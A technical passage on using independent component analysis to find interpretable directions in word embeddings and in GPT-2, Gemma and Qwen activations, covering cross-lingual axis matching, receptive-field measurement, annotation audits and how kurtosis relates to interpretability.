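Li and colleagues tested how many of the 300 axes are reliable by running ICA ten times on the English, Japanese and Chinese embeddings and grouping the results with Icasso. Of the 300 clusters per language, 118 in English, 64 in Japanese and 104 in Chinese had a quality score above 0.8, after which the scores dropped sharply. They then took the best 118 components from each language, including 54 Japanese components below that level, and tested statistically which ones corresponded across languages. They found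 47 groups, 26 of which spanned all three languages. About a third of the 354 components belonged to a group. Yamagiwa and colleagues' description of the axes as "nearly universal" is therefore too strong for the full set.

Five people fluent in all three languages also judged whether matched axes were similar. They gave the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364. Li and colleagues conclude that the axes agree fairly well with human judgement, but kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other and gives little information about whether they accepted the matches.

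### Contextual and image embeddings

Yamagiwa and colleagues used the same matching procedure to compare fastText with BERT, a transformer that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They fitted ICA to 100,000 BERT token vectors and again found many shared axes. On the axis for ships and the sea, two uses of "shore" to mean land by the sea scored high, while a third, in "shore up", scored almost zero. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira later found over 100 axes with meanings shared across GloVe, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M (*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, 2024).

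The 2023 study also covered five image models, using 100 pictures from each of 1,000 categories. In several models, one axis responded to pictures of bottles and beer, and the matching fastText axis had high scores for "beer", "bottle" and "wine". The reference model was trained on images and text together, which could explain its match with fastText, but models without such training also shared its axes.

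This kind of matching can confirm a BERT axis only if it has a counterpart in a context-free embedding. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and fastText's have 300, so at least 468 BERT axes have no match. These would include any axes that respond to grammar, position or passage topic and have no equivalent among word meanings.

### Similarity as a sum over axes

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. After whitening, rotation and scaling to unit length, this is a sum with one term per axis:

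$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} \hat{s}_\ell(u)\,\hat{s}_\ell(v).$$

In the 2024 study, Yamagiwa and colleagues compare "ultraviolet" and "light" in 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings. The cosine similarity is 0.485, which is the sum of the products of the two words' scores on each ICA axis. On an axis that they label "spectrum", the words score 0.535 and 0.554, and the product, 0.296, is 61% of the total. The next largest products are 0.030 for chemistry, 0.022 for function words (such as "the" and "of") and 0.014 for boxing. PCA axes give the same total, but as a sum of many small terms with no obvious meaning.

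They interpret only scores above about 0.21. This cutoff is based on the scores a randomly oriented vector would give, which follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$, and it corrects for testing 300 axes. "Ultraviolet" exceeds the cutoff on the axes for spectrum, chemistry and space. "Light" exceeds it on the axes for spectrum, function words and boxing, the last presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. All uses of "light" contribute to a single vector, and ICA can separate some of them, but it cannot identify which use a particular sentence involves.

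### Dependence between components

ICA assumes independent sources, but the components it finds in embeddings are only uncorrelated. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the remaining dependence by averaging the product of two squared scores over all words:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i^2 s_j^2] = 1 + \mathrm{Cov}(s_i^2, s_j^2).$$

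This measure equals 1 for independent components with unit variance. A larger value means that words with extreme scores on one component also tend to have extreme scores on the other. The value is 1.927 for the dishes and beer components, and 0.990 for the dishes component and one whose top words include "statesman" and "astronomer". It is 2.323 for the DNA and acids components, with the largest contributions from words that belong to both subjects, such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose".

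A random factor shared by all coordinates, as in the earlier example, would make squared scores rise together for every pair. Some pairs stay close to 1, so such a factor cannot be the main cause here. Instead, more dependent components tend to be closer in meaning. To test this, Oyama and colleagues took each of 100 components and used GPT-4o mini to compare that component's top words with those of its most dependent component and those of a weakly dependent one. The model rated the most dependent component as more closely related in 69% of comparisons and the weakly dependent one in 27%. For the fifth most dependent component, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

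Although the dependence between components violates ICA's assumption, they also used it to show how the components relate to one another. They built a maximum spanning tree, which links 150 components without loops and makes the total dependence across the links as large as possible. Components for spacecraft, aircraft and ships are next to each other in the tree, as are those for licences, Windows and processors. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) instead arranges the components in a sequence, placing those with similar top words side by side.

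### Token embeddings in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

Liu and Han applied their fitting procedure to the embedding tables of three language models: 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Small, 256,000 in Gemma 2 2B and 248,320 in Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The embedding of "bank", for example, has components for meaning, spelling and frequency. In GPT-2, annotators labelled four of its five strongest components "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place", "Group, Team" and "Letter B" and could not interpret the fifth. Gemma's five were "Bank", "Common Word", "Money", "Hotel" and "Cook", and Qwen's were "Bank", "Simulation", "Common Words", "Money" and "Letter B".

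The same mixture complicates the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen". In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also scores highly on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", while the other strong components of "king" are "Letter K", a component for word structure and a component for common tokens. Subtracting "king" from "queen" therefore leaves a difference in spelling as well as in gender, and the difference between "man" and "woman" need not include the same change of letters. This may be one reason such analogies work only approximately.

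The components also reveal a gender asymmetry that a single difference vector would not show. The top five components of "queen" and "actress" include "Woman, Female", but those of "king" and "actor" include no male counterpart. "Father" does have one among its top five, labelled "Men, Male", and "mother" has both "Woman, Female" and "Birth, Pregnancy". "King" could still have a male component ranked below the top five.

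Heavy tails are weaker evidence of a meaningful component in these tables than in a million activations. In a table of pure noise with 256,000 rows and 2,304 dimensions, a direction pointing at a single row would have an excess kurtosis of about 21. A Gemma component for smiley emoji reaches 89, well above that level. Another, for forms of "kick", reaches only 13, so the evidence for it comes from its top tokens. Researchers cannot collect more rows to settle doubtful cases, because the table already contains the whole vocabulary.

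### Counting each word once

An embedding table gives every word one row, however often people use it. Activations collected from running text contain a row for each occurrence. This affects the mean and the covariance, and also which directions look heavy-tailed. For a property that a share $p$ of the rows have and the others lack, the excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

Suppose that 150 of 50,000 words are function words and that they make up 45% of running text. In the embedding table, $p$ is 0.003 and the excess kurtosis is about 328, which indicates extremely heavy tails. In running text, $p$ is 0.45 and the excess kurtosis is −1.96, close to the lowest possible value, so the same property no longer has heavy tails. Rare technical terms have higher excess kurtosis in ordinary text than in the table, because they make up a smaller share of the text than of the vocabulary.

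For their English embeddings, Yamagiwa and colleagues corrected for this by sampling 100,000 words at random in proportion to their frequency. The sample contained 14,942 different words, and they added one copy each of the 15,058 most frequent remaining words. Weighting words by frequency, or by frequency to the power of three quarters, worked best in analogy and word similarity tests that used few components per word. But they counted each word once when comparing languages, as Liu and Han did with each token in their embedding fits.

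Weighting by frequency makes the proportions of words more like those in running text, but every copy of "bank" still has the same vector. ICA of an embedding table therefore cannot show whether a model distinguishes the senses of a word, tracks a topic or detects repetition. Comparing embeddings with deeper layers is also difficult, since Liu and Han took their activations from running text. If a component appears in the embeddings but not in the first layer, the layer may have changed the representation, or the component may have lost its heavy tail because common words make up more of the data.

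## What do components of contextual activations respond to?

After a transformer layer, the activation for a word such as "bank" depends on the text before it as well as the word itself. A component of these activations might respond to the word, to a phrase that ends with it, or to a topic that began several sentences earlier. A list of top tokens often cannot show which. Liu and Han therefore measured how much preceding text each component needs. They also had annotators label a random sample of components and test the labels on new sentences.

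Their text came from Pile-10k, which contains 10,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, scientific papers and computer code. For the residual-stream layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, they fitted ICA to the activations at one million token positions. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the documentation of a later fit, lists 5.3 million candidate positions, so a million is about a fifth of Pile-10k. The choice of text probably affects which components appear, since several respond to XML tags, code indentation or legal citations, which would be rare in a collection of novels.

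### How much text a component needs

The effective receptive field (ERF) of a component is the average number of tokens, including the target token, that the model must read for the component to reappear. Liu and Han compute it as follows:

1. They find the token on which the component has its largest absolute score, and note the sign of that score.
2. They collect every token on which the component's score has the same sign and is more than half as large. This evidence set usually contains about 20 examples.
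3. For each example, they run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens up to and including the target, and so on up to 11 tokens. After each run, they recompute all the component scores at the target.
4. They stop at the first length that puts the component among the 15 largest absolute scores with its original sign. If no length does, they assign the example a length of 11 and mark it as unrecovered.

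If $k_j(x,t)$ is the resulting length for target position $t$ in text $x$, and $\mathcal{E}_j$ is the evidence set of component $j$, then

$$\mathrm{ERF}(j) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_j|}\sum_{(x,t)\in\mathcal{E}_j} k_j(x,t).$$

Because the ERF is an average over examples, components that behave differently can have the same ERF. If 15 of 20 examples need only the target token and the other five are never recovered, counting as 11 each, the ERF is (15 + 55)/20 = 3.5. A component that needs three or four tokens every time can have the same ERF.

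In all three models, most components in the early layers need only the target or a short suffix, though some already depend on context. Components that need longer suffixes become more common with depth, but many local components remain even in the last layers. The components with the longest ERFs, including those that 11 tokens could not recover, are often most common in the middle layers.

The 50 Gemma components that Liu and Han sampled for their audit roughly show this pattern across the model's layers, numbered 0 to 25. Eight of the nine sampled components from layers 0 to 5 have an ERF of 1. The four with an ERF of 8 or more come from layers 6, 10, 13 and 18. In layers 19 and 20, components for the letter X and the word "out" still need only the target token. The 50 Qwen components do not show the middle-layer peak. Their four longest ERFs are in layers 6, 19, 19 and 23, but samples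 of this size are weak evidence about the shape of the distribution.

### The first token position

A one-token suffix makes the target the first token the model reads, unless a start token comes before it. The published definition of ERF passes only the suffix to the model, without a start token. First positions are unusual, and in the middle layer of GPT-2 they account for almost all of the dominance of the first principal component.

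The documentation of the later fits suggests that the handling of start tokens may differ between models. For Gemma, the software puts a start token before each document and leaves that token out of the fitting data. If the ERF calculation also added a start token, the target in a one-token suffix would be in the second position. *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* lists no start token, and that fit used all 5,468,216 positions, including the first position of each document. These are not the fits in the preprint, so they do not establish how Liu and Han calculated the published ERFs.

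If GPT-2's input has no start token, a massive activation could dominate the target word's activations when the word comes first. Row normalization would then shrink the word's contribution to the scores, and its component might drop out of the top 15. This would raise some ERFs from 1 to 2. It could not produce an ERF of 8 or more, because the target is no longer first once any context precedes it, so the middle-layer peak needs another explanation.

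Short suffixes can also make an ERF too low. Annotators labelled one component in layer 9 of GPT-2 "Early Doc Position". Any suffix of 11 tokens or fewer puts the target near the start of the text, which is what this component responds to. The component could therefore reappear after one token, even though its response in the full document depends on how much text comes before the target.

### An audit of 150 components

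Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Five of the 150 came from embedding tables and the rest from the residual stream. A component's positive and negative scores can mark different patterns, so annotators labelled only the side with the largest absolute score.

They first checked the ERF to judge how much text they needed to read, then examined a fixed set of high-scoring examples. If the pattern was unclear, they also looked at middling scores, scores near zero and scores of the opposite sign. After proposing a label, they tested it on matched sentences they wrote themselves. For components that depended on context, they also removed the preceding text bit by bit. They revised the label until it held up, then rated their confidence in it. A high rating means the label consistently explains the component's behaviour, and a low rating means it explains only part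 of it.

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

High-confidence labels cover 85% of the 150 sampled components. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78 to 90%, and other annotators might apply a different standard.

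Annotators also recorded what kind of pattern 143 components respond to, including one whose label was unclear. They classed 54 as responding to a particular word or group of words, 33 to short phrases, and 11 to surface form, such as an initial letter. Together these are 69% of the 143. Another 20 track the structure or topic of a sentence. The remaining 25 respond to position in the text, a broad topic or genre, words much earlier in the text, or more complex conditions. Of those 25, 13 are from Gemma. One Gemma component, in layer 13 with an ERF of 8.6, responds when a text refers back to one of two alternatives it has just introduced. Another, in layer 23, responds to British civic information.

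A component's ERF does not always match the kind of pattern it responds to. Annotators classed a Gemma component for Turkish as global, but its ERF is only 1.2, presumably because a fragment of a Turkish word is often enough to identify the language. ERF measures how much text is enough to restore a component's activation in its strongest examples, so text further away may still affect it.

### Testing labels on new sentences

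The next table gives the scores of three GPT-2 components on four test sentences each. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1 over the fitting data, so a score of −22 is about 22 standard deviations from the mean. The sign only indicates which side of the component the label describes.

| Component | Should activate | Should not activate |
|---|---|---|
| "After", layer 0 | −22.4, −22.7 | −1.0, +1.5 |
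| Scientific research or citation, layer 7 | −9.5, −16.0 | −2.1, +0.1 |
| Gaming language, layer 10 | +21.5, +16.4 | +0.2, −0.3 |

The "After" sentences mentioned earlier come in pairs, with "when" or "through" replacing "after" in one sentence of each pair. One pair is about going out to play after finishing homework, and the other is about a puppy running after a ball. The component responds almost equally to "after" in both pairs, although only the homework sentence is about time. It seems to track the word rather than the idea of one event following another, as one would expect from a first-layer component with an ERF of 1.

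The gaming component depends on more than the target word. It scored +16.4 on "by" in a sentence about healers in a game who "get overwhelmed by the damage", but −0.3 in a sentence with the same structure about a manager and a team's workload. Neither "by" nor the two words before it are related to games, so the component must respond to something earlier in the sentence. Its ERF is 3.2, which is shorter than the context that seems to matter here. ERF is calculated from the component's strongest examples in the Pile, which may contain more obvious gaming words close to the target.

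The ERF rule can count a component as recovered when little of its original response remains, so some ERFs may be too short. In one of the citation tests, a control sentence scored −2.1, which had the expected sign, and the component ranked 14th among all components at the target. Annotators treated this as a failure to activate because the matching sentence scored −9.5. The ERF procedure would have counted the same result as a recovery because it considers only rank and sign.

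A fixed cutoff of 15 also admits different shares of components in different models, about 2% of GPT-2's 768 but only 0.7% of Gemma's when a layer has all 2,304. On the project's website, ICA Lens calls ERF a "useful heuristic" and suggests comparing recovery criteria and testing its robustness. For now, broad differences between layers are more trustworthy than the exact ERF of a single component.

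### The second audit

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels. For each component, the expert reviewed the evidence and the existing label, ran new test sentences through the model, and scored the label's support from 0 to 10. The expert found 121 labels supported and the other six partly supported, and 112 labels scored at least 8.

The auditor also suggested more precise labels, which sometimes changed the meaning considerably. "Scientific research, Citation" scored 9, but the auditor changed it to "scientific reference-title final period", which describes a punctuation mark in a bibliography. A GPT-2 component labeled "If-condition" responded to the comma or "then" after the condition. In Qwen, the label "Is, Was, Has" scored only 5, and the auditor narrowed it to "is" or "was" after a certain kind of introduction.

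These results show that the labels are usually roughly right, but they do not measure how often two people would independently choose the same label, because the auditor knew the first label and could look for ways in which it was right. The audit also left out the 15 components with medium- or low-confidence labels, so it cannot show whether labels with higher confidence ratings are more accurate.

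### Four uses of "bank"

To see how components combine at a single token, Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that contains "bank" four times. In it, Maya goes to a bank to deposit a check and later sits on a grassy riverbank. The last sentence recalls both places, first "a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults" and then "a bank of earth holding the river in place". They listed the five components with the largest absolute scores at each use. The table shows the finance-related components that appeared in the top five at four of GPT-2's layers.

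| Layer | First financial use | First river use | Second financial use | Last river use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Business | None | Business; Pay | Business; Pay |
| 6 | Financial; Dollar, Euro | Financial | Financial | Financial |
| 8 | Financial; Dollar, Euro | Financial | Financial | Financial |
| 10 | Department; Investment; Dollar | None | Department; Investment | Department; Investment |

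The first use of "bank" in the river sense comes after "sitting on the grassy". By layer 10, the strongest components of its activation include "Crouch, Sit", "Body Movement" and "Area, Field". None of these means "riverbank". The activation combines parts of the scene rather than representing one of two dictionary senses.

The finance components at the last river use of "bank" are reasonable given the text before it. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at this "bank" cannot depend on the later words "of earth holding the river in place". The text just before it describes a bank with accounts and vaults, then continues with "then a". A component called "Repetition" is also among the top five in layers 6 and 8, and "bank" has already occurred three times by that point.

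The missing context may be only part of the explanation. "Financial" also appears at the first river use in layers 6 and 8, even though "grassy" comes immediately before "bank". The model may still be using the trip to the bank earlier in the paragraph, or the word "bank" may bring in a financial association that later layers remove. To test this, one could change the ending to "then an earthen bank", so that the clue comes before the target, and repeat the comparison without the earlier visit to the bank.

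Qwen shows a similar pattern. In layer 21, the component "Payment, Credit" is in the top five for both financial uses and the last river use, but not for the first river use. Gemma is harder to interpret because, in its layer 9, at least two of the five strongest components have no label at three of the four uses. The random audit gave some label to 95% of components, but that figure counts every component equally, so it does not measure how much of the activation at a particular token those labels describe.

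One could measure this by dividing the sum of the labelled components' squared scores by the sum for all components at the token. If the other 767 components have an average squared score of 1, a score of −22.4 for "after" would account for about 40% of the total. For a token such as "bank", whose activation combines many components, the five strongest may account for much less.

Liu and Han also followed two layer-6 components of GPT-2 across whole sentences. The component they labelled financial stayed near zero in a sentence about studying at a library. In the sentence about Maya's visit to the bank, it became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The other component responded most strongly near "to study" in "arrived at the library to study", and also responded to Maya stopping at the bank and waiting in line. These passages share a construction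 in which someone goes to a place for a purpose, and a label based only on the highest-scoring token would have missed it.

### Would other directions pass the same audit?

The audit lacks a control group, which matters because a direction's top examples can look alike even if the direction does not represent a concept. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to look for patterns in the ten sentences that scored highest on a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets for 25 of BERT's coordinates, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that are close together in BERT's space tend to have similar meanings, and the extreme end of any direction may select sentences from one small region. The same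 direction could also appear to represent different concepts in different collections of text.

Random baselines can also get high automated ratings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The trained SAEs had an interpretability score of 0.90, and the random baselines had 0.87. An 85% success rate for ICA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what random directions or SAE features would achieve under the same procedure.

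Liu and Han's sentence tests are a better safeguard than top examples alone. The scores for "after" are very unlikely to come from a random direction. A random direction in GPT-2's whitened space typically has a dot product of 0.036 with any given component, so a score of 22 on that component would add only about 0.8 to the random direction's score. The highest of a million scores on a nearly Gaussian direction would be only about 5. The lack of a random-direction control therefore barely weakens the case for the "After" component, but it leaves the overall success rate uncertain, because nobody knows how many random directions the annotators would have labelled with high confidence from weaker responses.

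The annotators also wrote their own test sentences and revised their labels after seeing the results. This is a sensible way to find a good description, but testing a revised label independently requires new sentences. The second auditor supplied some, though only after seeing the label and the evidence. Sampling only converged components is a smaller concern, since at most about 5% of the components in an accepted layer did not converge.

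A blinded comparison could borrow from several studies of SAEs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 features of Pythia-2.8B and seven judged 192 features of Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and did not know which SAE or layer each came from, although a technical problem led them to rate Gemma's attention features separately. Raters in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) saw examples from the full range of a feature's activity, which guards against labels that fit only the extremes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated randomly chosen SAE features and neurons on the same 100-point scale, giving the features an average of 52.8 and the neurons 32.6.

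For ICA, a blinded comparison would mix independent components with random directions, principal components and SAE features from the same layers. Raters would see one side of each direction, with examples chosen at the same points in every direction's distribution. They should not see a direction's kurtosis or ERF. Random directions are nearly Gaussian, so raters could identify them from kurtosis alone.

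One person would label each direction, and another, given only the label, would predict which passages from unseen documents activate it. The researchers would set the activation threshold beforehand and express it in standard deviations, because a rank among ICA components has no direct equivalent for a single random direction. With 150 directions of each kind, a difference between success rates of 85% and 75% would be just large enough to detect.

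## What does a heavy-tailed projection reveal?

Of the 150 components in Liu and Han's audit, 149 have positive excess kurtosis. The simplest explanation for a heavy tail is that the direction responds strongly to something rare. Under a few assumptions, we can calculate how rare that thing is, and the same calculation shows which properties a search for heavy tails will tend to miss.

### Rarity and dilution

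Suppose that a property adds a fixed amount to a projection on a share $p$ of tokens and nothing on the rest. If that amount is 1, the projection has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Its fourth central moment is

$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 = p(1-p)\,[1 - 3p(1-p)].$$

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives the formula used earlier for function words:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

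A property present in one token in 100 gives an excess kurtosis of about 95, and one present in one token in 300 gives about 295. Excess kurtosis falls to zero at $p \approx 21\%$, stays negative up to 79%, and is positive again above that, where the absence of the property is rare. At 50% it is −2, the value Forré lists for a fair coin scored +1 or −1.

Real projections also contain other activity. Suppose that the property supplies a share $a$ of the projection's variance and independent Gaussian noise supplies the rest. The excess kurtosis of a variable times its squared variance is its fourth cumulant. Fourth cumulants of independent variables add up, and a Gaussian's is zero, so

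$$\kappa = a^2\left(\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6\right).$$

| Share of tokens with the property | Property alone | Half of the variance | A tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 249 | 10 |
| 0.33% | 295 | 74 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 95 | 24 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 50% | −2 | −0.5 | −0.02 |

Rarity also reduces the share $a$, so a property can be too rare to produce the heaviest tail. If a property shifts the projection by $s$ standard deviations of the noise, the excess kurtosis peaks at roughly $s^2/4$, when the property supplies about half of the variance. With $s = 10$, the peak is about 24 and occurs when 0.9% of tokens have the property. When only 0.1% of tokens have it, the excess kurtosis is 8.2, as in the first example of a rare feature.

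The formula gives a plausible answer for the GPT-2 component "After", which has an excess kurtosis of 298 and scored about 22.5 standard deviations from the mean on the annotators' test sentences. When a rare property occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and shifts a projection by $D$ of the projection's own standard deviations, its share of the variance is $a \approx pD^2$, and therefore the excess kurtosis is $\kappa \approx pD^4$. For "After", this means the property occurs on about one token in 860 and supplies 59% of the component's variance. The word "after" makes up roughly one word in a thousand of ordinary English, so a simple detector for it could account for nearly all of the tail.

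The gaming component has an excess kurtosis of only 31, but its test scores of 16.4 and 21.5 imply a rarer property, present on roughly one token in 2,000 to 7,000. That property accounts for only about a tenth of the component's variance. Ranking by kurtosis would put the "After" component far ahead, mainly because other sources contribute less to its projection.

These estimates assume a property with a fixed strength. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook on the mathematics of learned representations, uses a model in which each source is nonzero with probability $p$ and its nonzero values are Gaussian. The textbook points out that under this model, algorithms for ICA and for dictionary learning can solve each other's problems. The excess kurtosis of such a source is $3/p - 3$, which is 297 when $p$ is 1% and still 3 when $p$ is 50%. One therefore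 cannot infer a property's frequency from its kurtosis without knowing how its strength varies, and a common property can have a heavy tail if its strength varies enough.

### Why most directions look Gaussian

Heavy tails would be uninformative if most directions had them. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian if, roughly, the data points have similar lengths and most pairs of them are close to perpendicular. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

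The projection of a fixed activation of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions onto a random direction has a distribution close to a Gaussian with standard deviation $r/\sqrt{d}$. If two activations are nearly perpendicular, their projections onto the same random direction are nearly independent. A million activations with similar lengths and few close neighbours therefore give a histogram much like a million draws from a single Gaussian. If their lengths differ, the histogram mixes Gaussians of different widths, which produces heavy tails.

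This argument does not require the data to be Gaussian, so a bell-shaped histogram on a random direction is not evidence that the activations lack structure. The median excess kurtosis among the audited GPT-2 components is 23.5. If 768 independent sources each had that value, the earlier formula for mixtures would give random projections an average excess kurtosis of only 0.09.

Histograms of the residual stream can also mislead when they pool coordinates with different variances, because pooling can fatten the tails even if every coordinate is Gaussian. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, pools all the coordinates in its histograms of GPT-2 Medium activations and describes them as nearly Gaussian with extreme outliers. Some readers disagreed in the comments. One found that exponential tails fitted the curves better, and another suggested that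 they were mixtures of many Gaussians, one for each natural class of input. Kurtosis along a single direction avoids the problem because it doesn't pool coordinates.

### Three families of directions

For each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, Liu and Han projected a million normalized activations onto random directions, the decoder directions of a public SAE, and their own independent components. In all three models, median excess kurtosis stayed close to zero for random directions, was clearly higher for SAE directions and was highest for independent components. The audited components have a median excess kurtosis of 23.5 in GPT-2, 17 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen.

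Independent components were bound to do well in this comparison, because FastICA selects directions for being non-Gaussian. Liu and Han present the result as confirmation that the fit achieved its statistical objective. They also appear to have used Pile-10k for both the fitting and the comparison, without separate test documents. Of the chance tails discussed earlier, only those from repeated passages are likely to be large enough to matter. Recomputing kurtosis on new documents would show whether they affected the result.

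The comparison with SAEs is less fair. Liu and Han used ICA's reading directions but the SAE's decoder directions, which are writing directions. A reading direction cancels the activity of the other components, whereas a writing direction picks some of it up. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the sources have an excess kurtosis of 3 and the writing directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Projecting on the first reading direction recovers the first source exactly, with its excess kurtosis of 3. Projecting on the first writing direction gives $s_1 + 0.6\,s_2$, with an excess kurtosis of

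$$\frac{3\,(1 + 0.6^4)}{(1 + 0.6^2)^2} \approx 1.8 .$$

The decomposition is perfect in both cases, but the measured kurtosis is almost 40% lower along the writing direction than along the reading direction. A fairer comparison would use writing directions for both methods, or ICA's reading directions and the SAE's encoder directions.

Even a projection onto the encoder direction would leave out the SAE's final step, which sets weak responses to zero. With noise, the rare feature from the first example has an excess kurtosis of only 8.2. If a threshold removed all the noise without changing the feature's strength, it would be 995. So although the measurement supports the claim that SAE directions are unusual compared with random ones, it does not establish that ICA isolates rare properties better than an SAE.

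### Are heavier tails easier to interpret?

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues looked for a relationship between kurtosis and interpretability. For each SAE feature, GPT-4 read five text fragments on which the feature was highly active and proposed an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, five on which it was highly active and five chosen at random. The feature's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

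The scores correlated weakly with the shape of the activity distribution. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.19 for skewness and 0.24 for kurtosis, but its table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Even the largest accounts for less than 6% of the variation in scores. The table gives a correlation of 0.02 for variance, which PCA uses to rank directions.

Cunningham and colleagues proposed that interference from other active features should be roughly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, so real features should stand out by their heavy tails. They used this idea to explain why ICA did best among the alternatives to SAEs that they tested. Their correlations test the idea indirectly because they were computed from SAE activations after the ReLU, which are zero whenever the feature is inactive. The kurtosis of such activations depends heavily on how often the feature is active.

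Liu and Han's audit allows a more direct check because it lists each component's kurtosis and the annotators' confidence in its label.

| Excess kurtosis | Audited components | High-confidence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| 2 to 10 | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| 10 to 30 | 59 | 52 (88%) |
| 30 or more | 55 | 52 (95%) |

The success rate differs mainly between components that are close to Gaussian and all the others. Above an excess kurtosis of 2, it rises only slightly, even though kurtosis goes up to 298. If SAE features behave similarly, and nearly all of them have heavy tails, one would expect a weak correlation like the one from 2023.

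ICA cannot identify the axes of several Gaussian sources, but FastICA still returns a full set of directions. This may explain the first row, where nine of the ten components have an excess kurtosis between 0.2 and 1.2. Many of these may be arbitrary axes in a nearly Gaussian remainder of the space, in which case they would have no meaning for annotators to find.

The evidence is limited because it covers only ten components and the boundary of 2 comes from looking at the results. Liu and Han's software also displays each component's kurtosis beside its examples, so seeing a low value might have made annotators less confident.

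The exceptions include components with low excess kurtosis that are easy to interpret and components with high excess kurtosis that are hard to interpret. A Gemma component with an excess kurtosis of only 1.2 received a high-confidence label. It responds to sentences in which something happens or changes after a time expression, and the second auditor described it in much the same way. Another Gemma component has a value of 75 and responds to apostrophes, but nobody could work out which ones. A Qwen component reaches 184 because of what the annotators labeled, with low confidence, as a memorized string in a code snippet. Its heavy tail may reflect repeated text in Pile-10k more than a general property of code.

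### Tails and context

Liu and Han also compared kurtosis with the effective receptive field (ERF), the number of tokens needed to reproduce a component's response. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings, was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Components with heavier tails therefore tend to need fewer tokens, although with a lot of variation.

The audit shows the same pattern. Among the high-confidence components of Gemma and Qwen, the 32 that depend only on the target token have a median excess kurtosis of about 56, compared with 15 for the 23 with an ERF of at least 4. Individual words and symbols are often rare and trigger a response of nearly constant strength, so they are close to the on/off case in the formula. A topic such as immigration policy affects many tokens in a passage, probably to different degrees.

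Liu and Han use this correlation to explain why kurtosis might predict interpretability. When a component responds to a word or short phrase, the trigger appears in every top example, but when it depends on earlier sentences, the trigger may lie outside the excerpt that an annotator or a language model reads. On this account, heavy-tailed components are easier to interpret because they tend to respond to local patterns, though Liu and Han treat the evidence as correlational.

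The Qwen audit supports the second half of the explanation. All 29 components with an ERF below 3 received high-confidence labels, compared with 9 of the 18 with an ERF of at least 4. But of the nine in the second group that didn't receive high-confidence labels, four also have an excess kurtosis below 2. Those four might be hard to label because they depend on a lot of context, or because they are arbitrary directions with no pattern to find. The sample is too small to separate these explanations.

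Part of the correlation may also come from how Liu and Han measure ERF. Their recovery rule depends on a component's rank, and an absolute score of 2.1 can be enough to pass, as in the citation test. At that threshold, a component that peaks at 22 could lose nine tenths of its response and still pass. A nearly Gaussian component, whose largest score in a million tokens is about 5, would fail after losing three fifths. The nearly Gaussian component would therefore have a longer ERF even if both components lost their responses at the same rate. One could check for this by requiring every component to recover a fixed fraction of its full-text score, such as half.

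### Heavy tails that need no learned concept

Unequal vector lengths and small samples can create heavy tails, as earlier sections explained. Other causes remain after row normalization and with any amount of data.

The most basic cause of a heavy-tailed projection is word frequency. Suppose an untrained lookup table assigns every token a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and a text is projected onto the vector of a token that makes up one in 1,000 of its tokens. The projection is 1 for that token and typically about 0.036 in size for the others, so the token's value is about 28 times the standard deviation of the rest. The formula gives an excess kurtosis of about 188, which is higher than for all but a handful of the audited components.

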